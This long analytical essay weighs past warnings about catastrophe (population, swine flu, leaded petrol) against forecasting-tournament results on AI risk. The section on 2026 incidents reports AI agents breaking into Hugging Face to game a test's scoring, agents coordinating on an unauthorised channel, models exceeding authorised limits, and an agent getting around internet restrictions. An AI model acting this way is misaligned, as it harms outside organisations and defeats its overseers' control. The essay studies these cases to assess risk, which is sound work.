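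Ehrlich later conceded that he had overstated his case and underestimated the Green Revolution. But PaperBackSwap also reports his claim that famine was averted partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. This argument that the warning helped prevent the disaster fails because lower birth rates reduce population too slowly. If annual population growth had dropped from 2% to 1.8% as early as 1970, the world would have had only about 2% fewer people by 1980. That might have eased some shortages, but it could hardly have saved hundreds of millions of people from a famine predicted for that decade.

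Ehrlich also defended his prediction in a letter to a newspaper, which Reason quotes. He wrote that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968, and that hunger and malnutrition were still killing more than five million children a year. Reason accepts the figures but replies that they are much better than what he predicted. The two figures are roughly consistent, since five million deaths a year for 36 years makes 180 million. They describe a dreadful, continuing toll of poverty and malnutrition, but Ehrlich had predicted that the food supply would fail on a vast scale in a particular decade.

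Paul Ehrlich never really gave up the general claim. In 2023 he wrote that if he was always wrong then so was science, since other scientists had reviewed his work, including *The Population Bomb*. But reviewers can only judge whether an argument is respectable when they read it, and they can't check a forecast against events that haven't happened. *False Prophets of Doom* says he came to think he had been too optimistic, because rich countries' consumption was leading to a bigger collapse. He may be right about some later collapse, but his forecast can't be proved wrong if he can keep moving the date.

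The mistake also did harm. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says that Ehrlich's book set off a wave of repression around the world. The book wasn't the only cause, because fear of population growth had been intensifying since the Second World War. Even so, Ehrlich's is the strongest of the five cases for discounting warnings. He was confident, gave a date and had contrary evidence in front of him, and people suffered from measures that his alarm helped to justify.

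### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The officials who prepared for swine flu in 1976 claimed far less than Ehrlich had. In January, several soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that blood tests indicated the new virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. An expert committee concluded that a pandemic was "a possibility".

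Officials had reasons to take the possibility seriously. People under fifty had no antibodies to the strain. A popular theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due. According to Hansen and Tickner, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Officials also had little time, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for several months.

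President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports that the 1957 influenza pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion and killed about 70,000 people, and that the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000. These figures give a rough action threshold, C / L. If the vaccine could have prevented the whole economic loss, the spending was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 2% for one like 1957's (135 / 7,000), or 3.5% for one like 1968's (135 / 3,900). If it could have prevented only half the loss, the thresholds double. Including a value for the lives lost would lower the thresholds.

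Ford could therefore reasonably have gone ahead even if he thought a pandemic was unlikely. The budget office did ask how likely it was. But "a possibility" could mean 1% or 40%, and the decision depended on which.

The programme vaccinated between 40 and 45 million people, and the epidemic never appeared. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they stopped the vaccinations. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would make about 450 cases among 45 million people, although it describes later research on the link as inconsistent. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Including legal costs, the programme cost roughly $225 million, which would raise the thresholds to about 3% and 6%.

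The virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including in places the American programme never reached, so nobody can credit the vaccine with stopping the epidemic. If the government had done nothing, the flu season would almost certainly have been the same, but without the extra cases of Guillain-Barré.

The outcome still doesn't show whether the officials overestimated the danger, since something with a 5% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. I think they are easier to criticise for how they responded. One member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. This would have cost nearly as much at first, but would have spared healthy people an injection they turned out not to need. The main objection was that the vaccine might reach people too late. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses when the outbreak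 arrived, and the officials feared that people would die waiting for the vaccine.

That was a serious objection in March, but it weakened as evidence arrived. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Officials went ahead with the programme even though its scientists knew of the British results. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), said that officials had reconsidered the programme after the trials.

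Sencer and Millar still defend the decision. They write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have outweighed its risks. Sencer had recommended the programme and lost his job after it, so he had a personal interest in the argument. Their argument is also incomplete, because storing the vaccine was also a precautionary option.

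### Seventy years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol drew warnings before it was in general use. General Motors wanted an additive to stop its engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. In 1922, according to the European Environment Agency, the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy roads and seriously endanger the public. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

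In October 1924 five men from one New Jersey plant died within days, some after hallucinations and paranoia, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at other plants. The manufacturers blamed carelessness and said that the risk to the public could not be judged from conditions in the factories. General Motors had paid for a government study of animals, on condition that the additive's maker could comment on and approve the drafts. The study found no danger to the public.

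At a conference in Washington in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the problem. His prediction now looks accurate. Emery Hayhurst, a public health official, answered that if the petrol was dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. That was a poor test for a poison that accumulates over years. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, and had written privately that he agreed with a colleague's objections to lead but feared that human progress couldn't continue under such restrictions.

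A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did the research. For the next forty years the manufacturers conducted and funded all the studies of the additive, while American cars came to emit up to 250,000 tonnes of lead a year.

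The United States phased out leaded petrol between the 1970s and 1995, partly out of concern for health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to its new cars.

The harm from leaded petrol was large, but it was spread so thinly that nobody could have seen it by looking at one street or one child. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in 1976–1980 nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, about three times the level at which American health officials now recommend intervention. McFarland and colleagues, whose estimate appears in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, calculate that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of the living American population by a total of about 824 million points, or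 roughly two and a half points each. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* also reports millions of premature deaths worldwide, a much vaguer figure.

The warnings about leaded petrol were right, but some later claims about the damage go too far. Several researchers have attributed most of the fall in American crime since the early 1990s to the removal of lead from petrol. Hall (2013), in *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that lead may have played a small part but probably can't explain such a large share.

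We can be fairly sure that earlier action would have helped, because later action did. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also removed lead from house paint and food-can solder during that period, so petrol doesn't account for the whole fall. Shanghai provides a cleaner comparison over a shorter time. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that 57.8% of the city's children had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre in 1997, when it began to phase out leaded petrol, and 25.7% did a year later.

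Most of the people who gave warnings in 1925 asked for a delay until someone had shown that the additive was safe. A delay would have had a drawback, since Midgley had estimated that alcohol made from farm waste, which also prevented knocking, would cost two dollars a gallon. But about two dozen other industrial countries were already using alternatives, mainly blends of petrol and alcohol. An American government report had described these alternatives a few days before the conference, but officials didn't release it in time. The Surgeon General had planned to spend two or three days on the alternatives, but the meeting ended in less than seven hours. The committee's final report left out one member's recommendation to keep looking for a substitute.

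## Forecasts and AI warnings checked against events

Ehrlich gave no probability for his famines, and the swine flu committee called a pandemic only "a possibility", so nobody can say how well calibrated they were. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 participants for numerical forecasts about threats to humanity. Eighty-nine were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the other eighty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts.

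Superforecasters earned that record mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a contest, sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015, in which scoring the forecasts identified people who did substantially better than the baseline. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts about the year 2100.

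### How to score a forecast about extinction

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how accurately they predicted the others' forecasts. FRI also offered prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better.

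The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it could still leave a few thousand survivors. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures for AI come from about thirty AI specialists, and those for all causes come from experts of every kind.

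| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and money offered for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, by Scott Alexander, the groups agreed closely where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

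All of these numbers may be too high or too low. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quote the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) as saying that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, FRI asked some people for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for odds in the form "1 in X". A commenter on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that asking for odds lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. An FRI employee replied that the format probably mattered less for experts, because they had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could turn 3% into a fraction of 1%.

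The experts were also an unusual sample, and half of them dropped out. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament. He thought that many superforecasters had dismissed recent progress as hype.

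The best evidence that the worried participants overestimated the risk is that, in both groups, those who predicted others' forecasts most accurately gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The five AI experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong.

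That explanation fits the data, but so does a less damaging one, since someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only after many more years of progress should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging one's colleagues is a real error, but a smaller one than misjudging the danger. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the views of other superforecasters, a small group who have often talked to each other. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

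### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than both the superforecasters and the experts.

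Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The next table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI systems.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

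If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts' combined probability for what happened would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the same advance in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leak putting the cost of training GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, at $63 million.

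Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Adjusting every expert forecast downwards would have improved the forecasts for climate technology but made those for AI worse.

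Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than most individuals and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Someone who wants to know next year's hydrogen price could reasonably extend the trend from the last few years instead of running a tournament, but that method is less helpful for a disaster with no earlier data points.

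### Why progress in AI doesn't settle the risk

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two judgments: how soon powerful AI will arrive, and how likely it is to do enormous harm once it exists. The sceptics in the tournament badly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, which bears mainly on the first judgment. They may also have underestimated the danger, but the benchmark results are weaker evidence of that.

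A survey after the tournament asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. With that assumption, the median estimate among those who answered rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts.

The experts' original estimate of extinction risk was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, it was six times as high. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by then, dividing each group's original estimate by its new one gives a rough implied probability that it will, about 23% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. By this calculation, disagreement about timing accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the original gap, and disagreement about what AGI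 would do accounts for a factor of six. The calculation is crude, because medians don't combine neatly and the two surveys defined extinction slightly differently. Still, a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming by 2070 would move to about 1%, which is lower than the experts' original estimate.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Two people could agree on the date of AGI while one imagines a cheap office worker and the other a system that outclasses every human institution. Benchmark results could change a sceptic's mind if they showed abilities the sceptic had ruled out. High exam scores are weaker evidence, because the sceptic can accept them and still deny that the system could kill a tenth of humanity.

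The groups' similar overall accuracy doesn't show that the worried participants are wrong either. If their high estimates came from generally poor judgment, they should have done worse on the 38 questions. FRI found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and estimates of each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

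This is evidence against the claim that warnings should be discounted because the people who give them are bad at forecasting. Those people may still have a bias that appears only in forecasts about the distant future, as Karger and colleagues suspect. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that some people see the world as more fragile than others do. We can't tell from the forecasts for 2024 who is right.

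### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

FRI next tried to find out why people disagreed so much. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

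The median estimate started at 25% among the worried participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Persuasion accounted for little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

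The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups could also summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived, it had often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

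The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they hardly expected to change their minds. For the pair of participants FRI used as typical, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

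The groups came much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the worried group gave 40%. Both groups also expected AI to surpass humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about what would follow and when. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

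Some of the sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. That is true of cheap precautions, but not of expensive ones that a 25% risk would justify and a 1% risk would not. In the tournament too, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 that FRI asked them to divide among ways of reducing existential risk.

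### Later panels and their limits

Forecasters outside the tournament have often given higher estimates. Alexander reports that the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered his own estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 33% to 20–25%. He wrote that he could not honestly go lower because he found some of the sceptical arguments McCluskey had heard poor.

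Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters with a strong record, published its members' working notes as well as their numbers. One member wavered between 0.2% and 20% on one of the questions. Another gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. This member put the chance of a million deaths from AI, including deaths in wars fought with AI, at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't, which implies a 40% chance overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). The tournament's definition of a catastrophe requires roughly 800 million deaths, so this estimate is of little use for judging that risk.

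People who forecast AI progress have mostly continued to underestimate it. The statistician and AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the results at first. By the second year the experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

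FRI repeatedly questions a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues in every mainly non-physical job. Even so, FRI concluded in another 2026 report on the panel that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

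Risk estimates from AI researchers, like those from professional forecasters, are hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have persuaded people, in which case the unworried experts' estimates are probably too low. Or people who were already worried may have sought out the arguments. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment that taught the ideas to a random half of the experts could.

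### What the AI warnings of 2019 and 2023 claimed

The people who forecast in tournaments are rarely the people whose warnings reach the newspapers. Critics say the public warnings about AI have been false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose, who chaired a panel on AI in late 2024, thought people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and none had ended the world. To test the critics' claim, we need to know whether the warnings were about those systems or later ones.

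The stock example of an AI warning is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the original announcement, cited "concerns about malicious applications", including the use of the program to write misleading news, abusive posts and spam, or to impersonate others. It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", which is more tentative than the common claim that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

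OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 itself therefore seems to have been exaggerated, although delaying its release may have prevented some misuse. OpenAI warned of spam and propaganda, not of a catastrophe, and stated its doubts openly, so critics are wrong to cite the warning as a failed prophecy of doom. It still counts as a small false alarm about a particular model.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter mentioned nearer harms, including propaganda and job losses, and also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Laboratories went on to train more powerful models and humanity survived, but that doesn't contradict the letter, which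 gave no date for this larger danger and used the word "eventually".

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Many leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. The statement gives no date or probability and makes no claim about any existing model. Eliezer Yudkowsky was far more confident in a *Time* article that spring, writing that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". His prediction depends on someone building such a system, and he also gave no date.

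In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he expected AI to become smarter than humans in five to twenty years. That forecast cannot fail before 2043. If it comes true, it will confirm his view of AI's abilities but won't settle whether such a system is a disaster.

No event before 2040 could refute the most famous AI warnings, so they can't yet be counted as failed or successful predictions. It is fair to criticize the signatories for asking for large, immediate precautions without saying how likely the danger was or when it would arrive. They would have given better evidence of their judgment by listing smaller events they expected along the way, with dates and probabilities.

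Some proposals for regulation also set low thresholds. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict requirements for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including a commitment to withdraw any that developers couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already published Llama 2, whose largest version used more than 10²³ operations according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and no disaster had followed. Regulating a model doesn't amount to predicting that it will do harm, but it does burden the developer. If models near the bottom of the range carry almost no risk, the proposal would have imposed that burden for very little benefit.

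### Restricted models and escaped agents in 2026

More recent warnings are easier to test because developers have said what a particular model can do. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

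A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the concern. The institute examined an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The result is good evidence that the underlying model had both the ability and some tendency to exceed its instructions. It doesn't show how often the public version would do harm, because the runs were simulated and the normal safeguards were off.

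Restricted releases will be hard to judge by their results. If nobody uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra for a serious attack, the restriction may have worked or the danger may have been small. The suspicion that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products is easier to assess. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to give up the sales.

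By then, AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, had attacked a real company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

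The attack supports several warnings that sceptics could once call speculative. Agents left the environment their developer thought it had confined them to, coordinated in large numbers, and harmed an outsider while pursuing a goal related to their assignment. The attack also supports the warning that a developer may not notice in time what its systems are doing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

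Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations since April. One of them published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. People had set up the cybersecurity tests wrongly, so human error is partly to blame. But many people who warn about AI expect such errors, and a safety plan that works only if every test is set up correctly is weak.

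Much of the case for catastrophe remains untested. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a test in hacking, so their willingness to break into computers came partly from the task. As METR describes it, their motive was much closer to cheating on an exam than to planning to take power from humanity. The attack fell far short of the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, and OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them. The incident can't resolve the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, or about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced AI.

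The attack also does not settle the question about METR that the two groups chose in 2023. The agents broke into a company and cooperated without permission, but the question is about AI copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A sceptic who gave that outcome a 1% chance by 2030 should probably now give it more, because the agents did some of the things that escaping would require. The sceptics estimated that a yes would raise their probability of existential catastrophe only to about 1%, so a partial step towards that outcome should raise it by less.

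The two groups had also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger, and the events of 2026 partly support each side. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, roughly as an optimist would hope. But its new precautions didn't prevent the next incident. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

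## What a record without catastrophe can show

The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company, and civilisation has so far survived all of the many technologies people have feared. A sceptic can point to this record without relying on the catalogues, which put the share of false alarms anywhere from 5% to 100%. The record is evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, and some researchers have argued that survival is no evidence at all.

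### Fifty technologies without a disaster

Surgeons face a similar question about a new operation that hasn't yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns them not to assume the operation is safe, and recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has been harmed, we can be 95% confident that the risk to each patient is at most about 3 / n.

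To apply the rule to technologies, suppose that each of n feared technologies had the same chance p of ending civilisation, and that what happened with one had no effect on the others. The chance that civilisation survived them all is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so anyone who claims a higher risk must believe that we have been very lucky:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

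The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For fifty technologies the bound is about 6%.

That is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, but the true risk may be far lower. For a single estimate, people often use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. After n cases without a disaster, the probability of each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average value is 1 / (n + 2). For fifty technologies this gives 1/52, or about 2%.

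| Chance that each technology ends civilisation | Chance of surviving all fifty |
|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a quadrillion |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

This record all but rules out a 50% chance that a typical feared technology ends civilisation, but it is only weak evidence against a 1% chance. Someone who began by thinking the risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should still give the 1% figure a probability of 39% after fifty technologies without a catastrophe. A 1% risk would still be serious, since another fifty such technologies would have roughly a 40% chance of including one that ends civilisation.

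Laplace's starting assumption is also odd. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, it treats the risk as equally likely to be above or below 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a new medical procedure. Another standard starting point, which statisticians also call neutral, would halve the estimate for fifty technologies to 1%. With no disasters to count, the estimate depends heavily on which assumption is chosen.

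Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what people already know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But the old agent harmed 15 patients in 10,000, and doctors have reason to expect a similar risk from the new one. With that knowledge included, their estimate is 0.022%, about eighty times lower than the 1.8% bound.

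Treating the bound as the estimate can do harm, as Smith found when his newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the best estimate put it at 5.3%. Relying on the bound, which had seemed the cautious choice, would have led a parent to worry too little.

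Technologies that might end civilisation have no equivalent of the old contrast agent, so a starting estimate of their risk has to come from physics, engineering or a view of how fragile societies are. If people's starting estimates are far apart, fifty cases without a catastrophe won't bring them close. Someone as confident in a low risk as if they had seen one disaster among a thousand technologies would lower their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.095%.

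### Which technologies count

All these figures assume fifty comparable cases, but the list of feared technologies includes products like hair dye and saccharin, which could never have ended civilisation. Adding more such products to the list doesn't strengthen the sceptic's case. If only five of the fifty could have ended civilisation, the bound rises to 45% and Laplace's estimate to 14%.

The opposite mistake is to remove each technology from the list once it has proved harmless, until only the frightening ones remain. Whoever makes the list has to judge each technology by what people could have known at the time. A person who gives AI a 50% chance of ending civilisation may also say that it is unlike anything before it. If that is true, the fifty cases neither refute nor support the estimate, which has to rest entirely on what makes AI different.

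The 6% bound also holds only if the cases are independent. Civilisation may have survived many of them for the same reason, for example because only rich governments could afford the most destructive machines. A technology that a small group could use would lack that protection, however many earlier technologies had caused no catastrophe. If the fifty cases fall into ten groups whose members would have succeeded or failed together, the bound rises to 26%.

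It is also too early to count nuclear weapons or AI as technologies that civilisation has survived, because countries still have the weapons and companies are still making AI more powerful.

### When each step is larger than the last

The rule of three treats every trial as equally dangerous. Alexander, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, describes a case where the danger rises with each trial. A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug, and his doctor says that nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him against going higher, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without trouble. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

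Suppose the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. Before the patient has taken anything, there is a 10% chance that it lies in the first 100 mg. Once he has survived 500 mg, it must lie in the remaining 500 mg, so the next 100 mg has a 20% chance of killing him. The risk of the next step rises with each one he survives, whereas the rule of succession would estimate that it falls.

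This version assumes that 1,000 mg is certainly enough to kill, which a sceptic would dispute. The last two columns of the table show the results if there is initially an even chance that the drug is harmless at every dose up to 1,000 mg.

| Dose survived | Next 100 mg kills, if the drug is certainly toxic | Next 100 mg kills, if it may be harmless | Drug is toxic at all, if it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
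| None | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 500 mg | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| 800 mg | 50% | 8% | 17% |
| 900 mg | 100% | 9% | 9% |

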